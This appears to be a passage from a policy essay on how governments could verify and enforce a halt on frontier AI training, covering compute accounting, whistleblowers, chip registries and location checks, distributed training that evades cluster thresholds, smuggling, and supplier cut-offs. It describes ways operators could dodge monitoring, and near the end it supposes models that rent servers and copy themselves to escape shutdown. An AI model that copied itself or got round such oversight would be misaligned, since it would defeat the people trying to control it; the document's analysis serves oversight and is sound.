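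Customs and bank records can reveal hardware that an operator has not declared. If a region imports far more AI chips than its known data centres need, somebody may be building a secret one. These records are less useful against a country that makes its own chips, and many purchases have innocent explanations. They also reveal little about how a company uses its chips if it is already known to own 100,000 of them.

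Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they may learn things that satellites can't show. But they usually can't reveal their sources, which makes it hard to convince anyone else. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq partly with intelligence about banned weapons, but later searches found no such stockpiles. If the United States or China accused the other of secretly training a model, other governments would want evidence they could check themselves.

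Outsiders therefore can't learn much without cooperation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state can't reliably learn the details of what a rival's computers are doing, even with spies and cyberattacks. They think these methods are mainly useful for checking whether a rival's declarations are complete.

### What inspectors can find

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. They can also install cameras to check that no chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that these measures could begin immediately if governments allowed them. The paper favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is concentrated.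 TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

Counting chips doesn't show what they compute. One proposed solution is "compute accounting", in which the operator lists every job its chips have run and inspectors check whether the list accounts for all the available chip time. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs and compare the results. If the list passes both checks, too little chip time remains for a forbidden run.

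A lower compute limit requires more precise accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and keeps them 40% busy, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a month. If inspectors account for 95% of that, 5×10²³ FLOP a month remains unexplained. An operator using only the unexplained compute would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, but two months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in some proposals.

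Rerunning jobs also requires the operator to hand over code, data and model weights, which it will want to protect from theft. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, though none exists yet. The operator would send the files there, and the centre's computers would check that they matched coded fingerprints taken while the jobs were running. The computers would report to the inspectors only whether the jobs had obeyed the rules.

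Inspectors can miss what happens at sites they don't visit. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not discover its secret weapons programme. To address this problem, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The host may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

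### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees know about violations that no instrument can detect, and governments could start a whistleblower programme without new technology. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people who reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

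That model would need some changes for an AI halt. A state that broke an international agreement might never pay the fine that would fund an informant's award, so other governments would have to fund it. They might also have to offer asylum to the informant's family. Employees may hesitate to contact the authorities, and a determined employer can stop them from doing so. It would help if inspectors regularly interviewed every employee in private, because nobody could then tell from the meeting alone who had talked.

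A violation is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each of n employees has an independent chance r of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1%, the chance of exposure is 87% for an operation that involves 200 people and 18% for one that involves 20. Real employees don't decide independently, since they may share the same loyalty or fear, so large secret projects can last longer than the formula suggests. Even so, whistleblowers are a stronger check on a huge training run than on a small research team.

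### Monitoring the chips themselves

Chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

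Each of the six layers is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a breach and failed independently, together they would catch seven out of eight breaches. But the layers that depend on people might well fail together, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach staff for interviews.

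Security features inside a chip could keep a record of the code it runs, or prove its location by how quickly it answers signals from computers at known places. But every party would have to trust the manufacturer, and millions of older chips would lack the features. Owners might also disable them, as happened with graphics cards that Nvidia began selling in 2021. The cards were designed to slow down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but by the following year miners had found software that removed the limit completely.

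Devices outside the chip may be easier to trust, because rival governments could inspect or build them together and attach them to existing hardware. Inspectors could compare the traffic between chips with the jobs the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The group could still answer customers' questions, which only requires sending text, but it could not efficiently train a model with other groups, because that requires exchanging much more data.

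Researchers differ on how soon these verification methods will be ready. Harack and colleagues think that focused work on devices outside the chip might take as little as several months, but they leave open how costly and difficult large-scale use would be. They judge that states can't verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until much more research is done. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board had the widest range of views on verification through hardware. The most optimistic expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

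These estimates all assume that somebody funds the work. A government that ordered a halt this year would have to rely on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that these are often adequate substitutes, since an inspector who can walk around a data centre doesn't need a chip that proves its location.

### How small a cluster would have to register?

A chip registry needs a minimum size above which sets of chips must be registered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that advocates a halt. The treaty would allow sets of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require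 approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI puts the computing power of 16 H100s at 15,840 teraFLOP per second, or 1.584×10¹⁶ operations. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds. If the chips do useful work at 40% of their maximum speed, a cluster at the threshold performs

1.584×10¹⁶ × 3.15×10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 2×10²³ FLOP a year.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. To match that in a year, an operator using only unregistered clusters would need 2,300 of them, or about 37,000 chips. Using less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast, would roughly halve those numbers. Either way, it would be hard to buy, install and maintain so many clusters without anyone noticing.

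The threshold becomes less protective as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. Training a model as capable as Grok-3 would then take only about ten clusters running for a year, which a small company could afford and hide.

Threefold is at the low end of the published estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. At the highest rate, about 38 clusters would be enough after one year, and after two years a single cluster could complete the run in under eight months. These figures are projected from recent trends, and nobody knows whether methods could keep improving that fast. But because the estimates vary so widely, an issuer can't say whether ten clusters will be enough for such a run in five years or in little more than one.

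A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but not for long. To offset threefold annual progress in training methods, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and possibly infeasible, so their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

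The restriction would help even if it only slowed progress. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that methods would still improve by 50% a year under such a treaty. After five years at that rate, the Grok-3 run would need about 300 clusters instead of ten.

### Training spread over many small sites

The example assumes that thousands of separate clusters can work together as well as one large one. Until recently, this was far from true. Chips constantly exchange updates to the model during training, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and share updates less often, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

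The draft treaty already prohibited this kind of training, because its definition of a cluster includes chips at different sites that work on the same job. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found a single site below the threshold, its owner could deny that the site was part of a larger cluster.

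In April 2026 MIRI therefore proposed a second limit. Operators would also have to register any cluster whose chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site normally needs enough memory for a working copy of the model, so some operators would choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. The new limit would force them to put fewer of those chips at each site. In MIRI's simulation, it nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites.

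The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. Each one needs premises, power and visits from technicians, and any of these could expose the operation. A government that would pay $1 billion for a secret model might well pay $2 billion, but keeping five times as many sites secret would be much harder.

The simulation also shows how weak existing thresholds could be. Rahman estimates that an operator could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for $1.6 million, using hardware in clusters too small to require registration. Exceeding the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $31 million, and exceeding California's 10²⁶ would cost about $3.8 billion. The operator would have about two years to finish.

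The higher figures are much less certain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. The simulation's main efficiency assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulation also assumes that the operator has enough good training data. Rahman considers the general finding robust but acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP.

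Critics of compute governance see distributed training as a fundamental problem. The researcher Mueller argues that AI runs on "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require total control of the world's networked computers. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

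Mueller's objection is strongest against searches for large buildings and weaker against a registry that tracks chips from the factory, since even thousands of small sites need chips and distributed training wastes some of their computing power. Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP this way costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. He considers chip tracking, whistleblowers, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary detective work the most effective countermeasures. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, which is mostly encrypted.

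Inspectors are also more likely to discover a longer operation. If their chance of discovering it is 5% each month, it is 26% over six months and 71% over two years. A cheat can finish sooner by using more hardware, but that means more sites and more people who might talk.

### Why research and internal use are harder to see

Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A developer can run it for its own staff on the same machines that serve its customers, and outsiders cannot distinguish internal use from customer use.

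Research can use even smaller clusters. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods using less computing power than eight H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI would register. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster in the world.

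But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips. Inspectors could therefore check the code for every training run at registered data centres for new methods, which may have been developed in breach of the halt. This review would fail if the researchers also had a large secret data centre.

Inspectors could also monitor AI researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. That is few enough to interview regularly, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would probably attract attention. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure also depends on researchers believing they would be caught, and verification is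 supposed to create that belief.

The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking or supporting limits on research, including sting operations, advance registration of research plans, software that monitors employees' computers, and AI systems that review a company's code and alert inspectors to possible violations. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automated review of code and model use to work best at known developers. Proving to inspectors that the reviewing software covers everything would still be difficult.

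AI may soon make a halt harder to verify. If models can do most research themselves, a secret project will need few human experts, and inspectors will lose their most likely informants. Models are also easier to copy and hide than researchers. Governments may find it politically easier to monitor software than people, but they can only monitor software running on chips they know about.

Some of these mechanisms could do serious harm. A government with the power to read researchers' messages or approve their publications could use it to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Scher acknowledges this, and the earlier treaty draft by Scher and colleagues calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". If scientists consider the monitoring abusive, they will also be less willing to report colleagues who break the rules, which would weaken one of the few methods available today.

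### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are probably the most practical way to check a halt on training or internal use at a known company. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. The closest precedent Scher gives is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations. Full-time auditors at an AI company would see changes that annual visitors would miss. They would also know what normal work looked like, so they could ask why a team had suddenly moved to another project or why the chips were busy during a supposed pause.

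The access outside evaluators need depends on what has been halted. To confirm that a training run has stopped, they need to see the queue of jobs on the company's chips and the records of what has already run. To confirm a halt on internal use, they need logs of who used which model. They should also see the company's bills from cloud providers, because a run on rented machines might not appear in its own records. Evaluators have usually received access only to a finished model for safety tests, so they could learn what that model can do but not whether the company has started training another.

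Evaluators' independence depends largely on who pays them and who can remove them. Nuclear inspectors work for the government, which limits how long each inspector can stay at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the staff. An evaluator who relies on the developer for access and future contracts has a reason to avoid conflict with it. The pledges of September 2026 are voluntary, so the companies could withdraw access if evaluators became inconvenient.

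A public employer doesn't guarantee independence either, even in bank supervision, which Amodei takes as his model. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against the bank, but the New York Fed denied doing so. A court dismissed her lawsuit, but recordings she had made of meetings led to a Senate hearing in 2014 on whether supervisors were too deferential to banks.

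Evaluators also need a duty to report. If a confidentiality agreement allows them to tell only the company that a halted run has resumed, the issuer won't learn about it from them. They should have to inform the issuer within a fixed time, perhaps a day, without asking the company's permission. They could leave trade secrets out of the report, since the issuer needs to know that a run has resumed and how large it is, but not how the model works. They should also have to report any refusal of access, because a company with something to hide would probably restrict access before falsifying its records.

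Companies could provide weaker evidence more easily. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but they would give several people a personal reason to refuse to take part.

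### Which halts can outsiders check today?

| What must stop | What outsiders can check today | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A public service | Whether customers can still use it | Access for staff or selected customers |
| All AI computing at a known site | Whether the chips have power, if inspectors can enter | Chips at other sites |
| Large training runs, while the chips keep serving customers | Job records and staff accounts, if the company admits evaluators | False records, or training disguised as other work |
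| All training above a limit, wherever it happens | Chip sales, tips from insiders and intelligence | Small sites with unregistered chips |
| Internal use of a particular model | Logs of its use, if evaluators can read them | Copies running outside the logged systems |
| Research into better methods | Interviews, code and research plans at known developers | Experiments on a few chips |

The broadest halts are the easiest to check. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips had no power. Inspectors would not have to understand code or trust records. But this would also shut down every useful service that ran on those chips, so governments would be reluctant to order it and keen to end it. An order that stopped only dangerous training would disrupt much less and be easier to sustain, but inspectors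 don't yet have a reliable way to distinguish that training from the chips' other uses.

A halt is easier to check before a dangerous model exists, because once it does, inspectors can't easily prove that a company has deleted every copy.

Existing methods may be good enough to verify a short halt at one company. Two or three evaluators with full access could have confirmed within days that Anthropic had delayed its large training run in November 2026. A company's staff could still lie to the evaluators, but many employees would know, and in a domestic case the company would risk prosecution. Confirming a long global halt would require chip registries and technical monitoring that nobody has built.

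### False alarms and missed breaches

Suppose monitors watch 1,000 data centres, two of which are breaking a halt. Their system catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 2% of honest sites. It would produce about 20 false alarms and two real ones, so a government that punished every flagged site would mostly punish companies that had obeyed.

Flagged sites that also fail a second check are much more likely to be real violators. If inspectors visit every flagged site and use a method that has the same error rates as the first check but makes independent mistakes, about 80% of the sites that fail both checks will be real violators. However, using both checks takes longer and catches 81% of violations instead of 90%. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which automatic signals from chips or reports from whistleblowers would trigger inspections.

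False alarms weaken a threat, as unclear orders do, because the issuer may punish operators that obeyed. In the earlier example, with a gain of $6 billion and a fine of $1.95 billion, each percentage point added to the chance of false punishment must come with at least a quarter of a point added to the chance of detection, or the operator has less reason to comply. With a $54 billion fine, the required increase in detection is nine-tenths of a point. An issuer that threatens to dissolve a company therefore needs much more accurate evidence than one that threatens a modest fine.

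Undetected breaches do the most damage when each party will stop only if the others do. A company or state that suspects its rivals of cheating may resume work even if those rivals are complying, and may be hard to reassure. Barnett points out that a monitoring system can fail merely because states think someone might have subverted it. Publishing the results of independent attempts to defeat the system would help, provided the testers withheld details of any flaws until engineers had fixed them.

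Operators can also exploit doubt by giving inspectors just enough information to keep a case unresolved. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate itself a violation. An AI halt order could do this by requiring the operator to preserve its job records and admit evaluators within, say, 48 hours of an alarm. The issuer could then punish a refusal, which is easy to prove, without first proving that a secret training run took place.

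## Can a halt be imposed through suppliers when the operator refuses?

The issuer of a halt can sometimes stop an operator without its consent by ordering other companies to withhold something the operator needs. The United States tried this with TikTok in January 2025. Congress had passed a law that threatened app stores and hosting companies, rather than TikTok, with fines of up to $5,000 for every user they helped reach the app while it stayed under Chinese control. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum possible fine was about $850 billion.

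TikTok went offline in the United States late on 18 January. It was back the next day, after the incoming president, Donald Trump, promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google still kept it out of their app stores until 13 February, when they restored it after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no fines.

In the compliance inequality, a supplier usually has a small G and a large F. Apple would lose only its share of one app's sales by obeying, and could lose far more by refusing. An order to a supplier may therefore work when the same order to the operator would not. The issuer must still be willing to enforce the order, and in this case the president was unwilling to do so.

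| Supplier | Who can order the cut-off | How fast it works | What it stops | Who else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Governments with power over the makers or their equipment, mainly the US | Months or years, since installed chips keep running | Growth in training | Harmless buyers in the same country, and the chip makers |
| Cloud providers | A government or court with power over the provider | Minutes to hours | Training and use on rented machines | Businesses that rely on the operator's models |
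| Electricity companies | National or regional governments | At once, unless the site has its own generators | All computing at the site | Everyone else with machines there |
| App stores | Governments of countries where the stores do business | Hours to days | New downloads and updates | People who use the app harmlessly |
| Payment firms | Governments, through sanctions | Days | Income, but no computing | Paying customers |
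| Internet providers | A national regulator or court | Hours to days | Most use inside one country | Users of anything else at the same address |

### Chips, cloud and power

A developer that already owns 100,000 chips can train on them for years, so a ban on new sales only makes it fall gradually behind rivals with newer hardware. A cloud provider can end a customer's training run within minutes by revoking its access. An American court could probably force the provider to do this, since a federal injunction against the developer also binds outsiders who knowingly help break it. However, a customer with a copy of its own software can rent machines elsewhere. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, about a day after warning it. Parler was back on other servers five weeks later, though a frontier training run would be much harder to move.

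Some developers are largely their own suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips and owns both a cloud business and an app store, so a government would have to order Google to cut itself off. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing but is also a large investor in it, so Amazon would lose money by enforcing an order against Anthropic.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a run, and the cloud provider would check the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. A government could then prevent a run by withholding permission, and nobody would lose a service they already used. A developer could avoid the scheme by renting compute in a country that had not joined it.

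Chinese companies have used a similar route around American export controls, renting restricted Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has restricted this by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips perform a little under 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so they would need about 49 years to match the computing used to train Grok-3. A company could do it in one year by renting the same amount from each of 49 data centres, if the data centres could hide that they were working together.

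The rule also applies to chips after their sale. A foreign data centre that starts renting installed chips to such customers needs new authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already doing so had 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so even this cut-off could take until mid-February 2027.

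A data centre might also contest the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power. Its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its authority, also suggests that it doubted its existing powers. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it may not enforce the rule very eagerly.

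Cutting a site's electricity stops all its computing. In June 2021, China's Sichuan province gave power companies two days to disconnect 26 suspected Bitcoin mines as part of a national crackdown. China's measured share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from over 40% that spring to zero in July. By September it was back to about a fifth, apparently because miners were operating in secret, though a large AI training run would be harder to hide.

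American data centres may become less dependent on the grid. Under a law President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, new ones must have plans to pay for any extra demand or build their own power sources, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. To halt a developer that ran its own gas turbines, the government would have to cut off the gas or send officials to the site.

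### Blocking the users

App stores, payment firms and internet providers can stop people from using a model, but they can affect training only by reducing the developer's income. Losing card payments can still change a company's behaviour quickly. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after *The New York Times* reported on videos of child abuse on the site. Within days Pornhub had removed most of its videos. A frontier developer with billions from investors could hold out much longer, and its business customers could pay by bank transfer.

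Italy's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much can stay available after an order. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The next day, before any order, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

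New users could no longer download the app, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website remained reachable in the days after the order. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, and by the end of the month Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds, where the Garante's order to DeepSeek had no effect. DeepSeek did not move quickly to satisfy the Garante, as OpenAI had in 2023. It did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can make things up.

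The blocks on Grok ended with more concessions. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's internet providers stopped translating Grok's web address into the number that computers use to find the site. Users could get round this with a virtual private network or another address service. Grok's account on X, which Malaysia had not blocked, also kept answering Malaysian users.

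In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X sent written commitments, but warned it would block Grok again if the violations resumed. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were probably only part of the reason X acted, since the Philippines had also blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

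A block that some users get around can therefore persuade a company to comply if the company wants to keep its users and reputation. Neither government was trying to stop xAI from training Grok's successor, and blocking a website could not have done so.

### How many chips get through

Four years of American controls on chip sales to China show how far a determined buyer can evade a supply ban. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted that month over the alleged diversion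 of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

MIRI's figure for 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000 a chip, so $160 million buys roughly 5,000 chips. Matching the Grok-3 training run would take about seven years with that many chips, or about seven months with $2 billion worth. If prosecutors prove the March charges, smuggling on that scale would supply enough chips to train a frontier model of early 2025.

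C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced smuggled chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asia. It also examined the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Front companies can deceive the manufacturer as well as resellers. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia dismisses the known diversions as negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has.

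Enforcement can also take years. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

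The US government's own policy could have put far more chips in China than the ring did. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is about 170 times as many chips as $160 million would buy. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its shipments.

### Chips that report where they are

Regulators could catch smuggling sooner if chips reported their location. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and attackers can fake them. In the leading alternative, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip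 takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

Checking the location of AI chips would be fairly cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Georgetown University's CSET found location checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended combining the checks with a few visits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, says prototypes already work on H100 chips.

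The main technical weakness is in verifying which chip is replying to the server. Chips identify themselves with a secret cryptographic key, and someone with physical access might extract it and answer from another device. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

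In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called a bill's requirements for chip location checks new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, though never in writing, that of course they could do such checks. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its tool to verify where chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

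The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, congressional leaders approved adding it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

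The separate Remote Access Security Act would remove the doubt about rented computing by explicitly giving the department authority over it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The Chip Security Act would do little to help halt an American developer, because it covers only exports. It would reveal a chip's location but wouldn't give anyone the power to switch it off.

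### Chips that need a licence to run

According to Reuters, Foster proposed in 2025 that chips without a valid export licence should not start up. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to check its licence before going online.

Under a renewable licence, a chip would stop or slow down unless it regularly received a new certificate signed with the licensing authority's key. A government could then halt an operator by letting its licences lapse, and shorter licences would make the halt faster. If licences lasted 30 days and expired evenly through the month, half of the operator's chips would still be running after 15 days. An emergency halt would need licences that lasted only hours, but then an outage of a few hours at the licensing authority could shut down every chip that depended on it.

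*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could also limit how many other chips it connects to. This would hinder large training runs much more than everyday use, because running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips. A government could use the limit to stop a company from training its next model while leaving the current one available.

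It would take years for these controls to apply to developers. No country requires licences of this kind, and companies would have to replace most of the chips they already own. Barnett adds that location checks would have to be always on, so that a chip worked only while its location was confirmed. Otherwise a smuggler could turn the check off.

A licensing system would also attract attackers, who could shut down chips in hospitals and power companies by stealing the signing key or disabling the licensing authority. Nvidia argued in 2025 that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, partly because hackers could exploit them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that location checks based on signal delay need neither. That is a good defence of the Chip Security Act, but it doesn't apply to licences because they are designed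 to work as a kill switch.

Governments could also abuse the system. A court has already ruled that the federal ban on Anthropic's products was retaliation, and an official who could let licences lapse would have a faster way to punish a critic. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through monitoring technology. This would make abuse harder, but any one party could then block a justified halt.

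Foreign governments also object that Washington could switch off computers on their territory. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. If foreign buyers moved to Chinese chips to avoid this risk, the United States would lose some of the control it had hoped to gain. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. Nvidia has since adopted its own tracking tool, which has weakened the claim that tracking can't work but has not reduced the worry about trust.

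### What copies put out of reach

Supplier control is most effective before a model exists, because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek's R1 can run on one server with eight H200 chips, which is small enough to escape registration under MIRI's draft treaty.

Barnett explains why a rival state could not confirm a developer's claim that it had deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every copy, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

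Domestic regulators can accept weaker proof than a foreign government might need. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Everalbum required a sworn statement that the company had deleted its models. Executives could be prosecuted for lying, which gives them a reason to tell the truth, but this would not reassure a foreign government that suspected the company's own government of keeping a copy.

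Models with open weights are even harder to control. Barnett thinks authorities might stop further spread if a developer had shared a model with a limited group, though they could not verify that nobody had made another copy. If thousands of people had downloaded it and it could run on unmonitored chips, preventing its use might be practically impossible. A future model that could rent servers and copy itself without human help would be harder still to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

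Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each would be. He considers five almost impossible to reverse:

- continued improvement in training methods, which lets smaller clusters produce the same model;
- new approaches that need far less compute, or that make a model more capable by running it for longer;
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model;
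- the release of such a model;
- the release of models that can operate and spread on their own.

All five involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Most hardware problems are easier to correct, though Barnett rates the wide spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. He rates four developments as reversible, including states' refusal of inspections and leaders' unwillingness to punish violations.

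### Must governments act before a dangerous model exists?

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are, and governments may recognise one only after passing it. The US order of June 2026 is a partial counterexample, since it halted two models that Anthropic had already released. But officials still had to trust that Anthropic had kept the weights secure. The order also did not contain the models in Barnett's sense, because Anthropic could keep using them internally.

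How much a surviving copy matters depends on the danger. If a model could help someone design a biological weapon, one copy on a few chips might be enough for a disaster. A model that is dangerous because thousands of copies could do AI research together would need a lot of hardware, which a government could limit through chip makers and cloud providers. A stolen copy also becomes less useful to an attacker once engineers have fixed the software flaws it can find, but defences against a new pathogen would probably take much longer to build.

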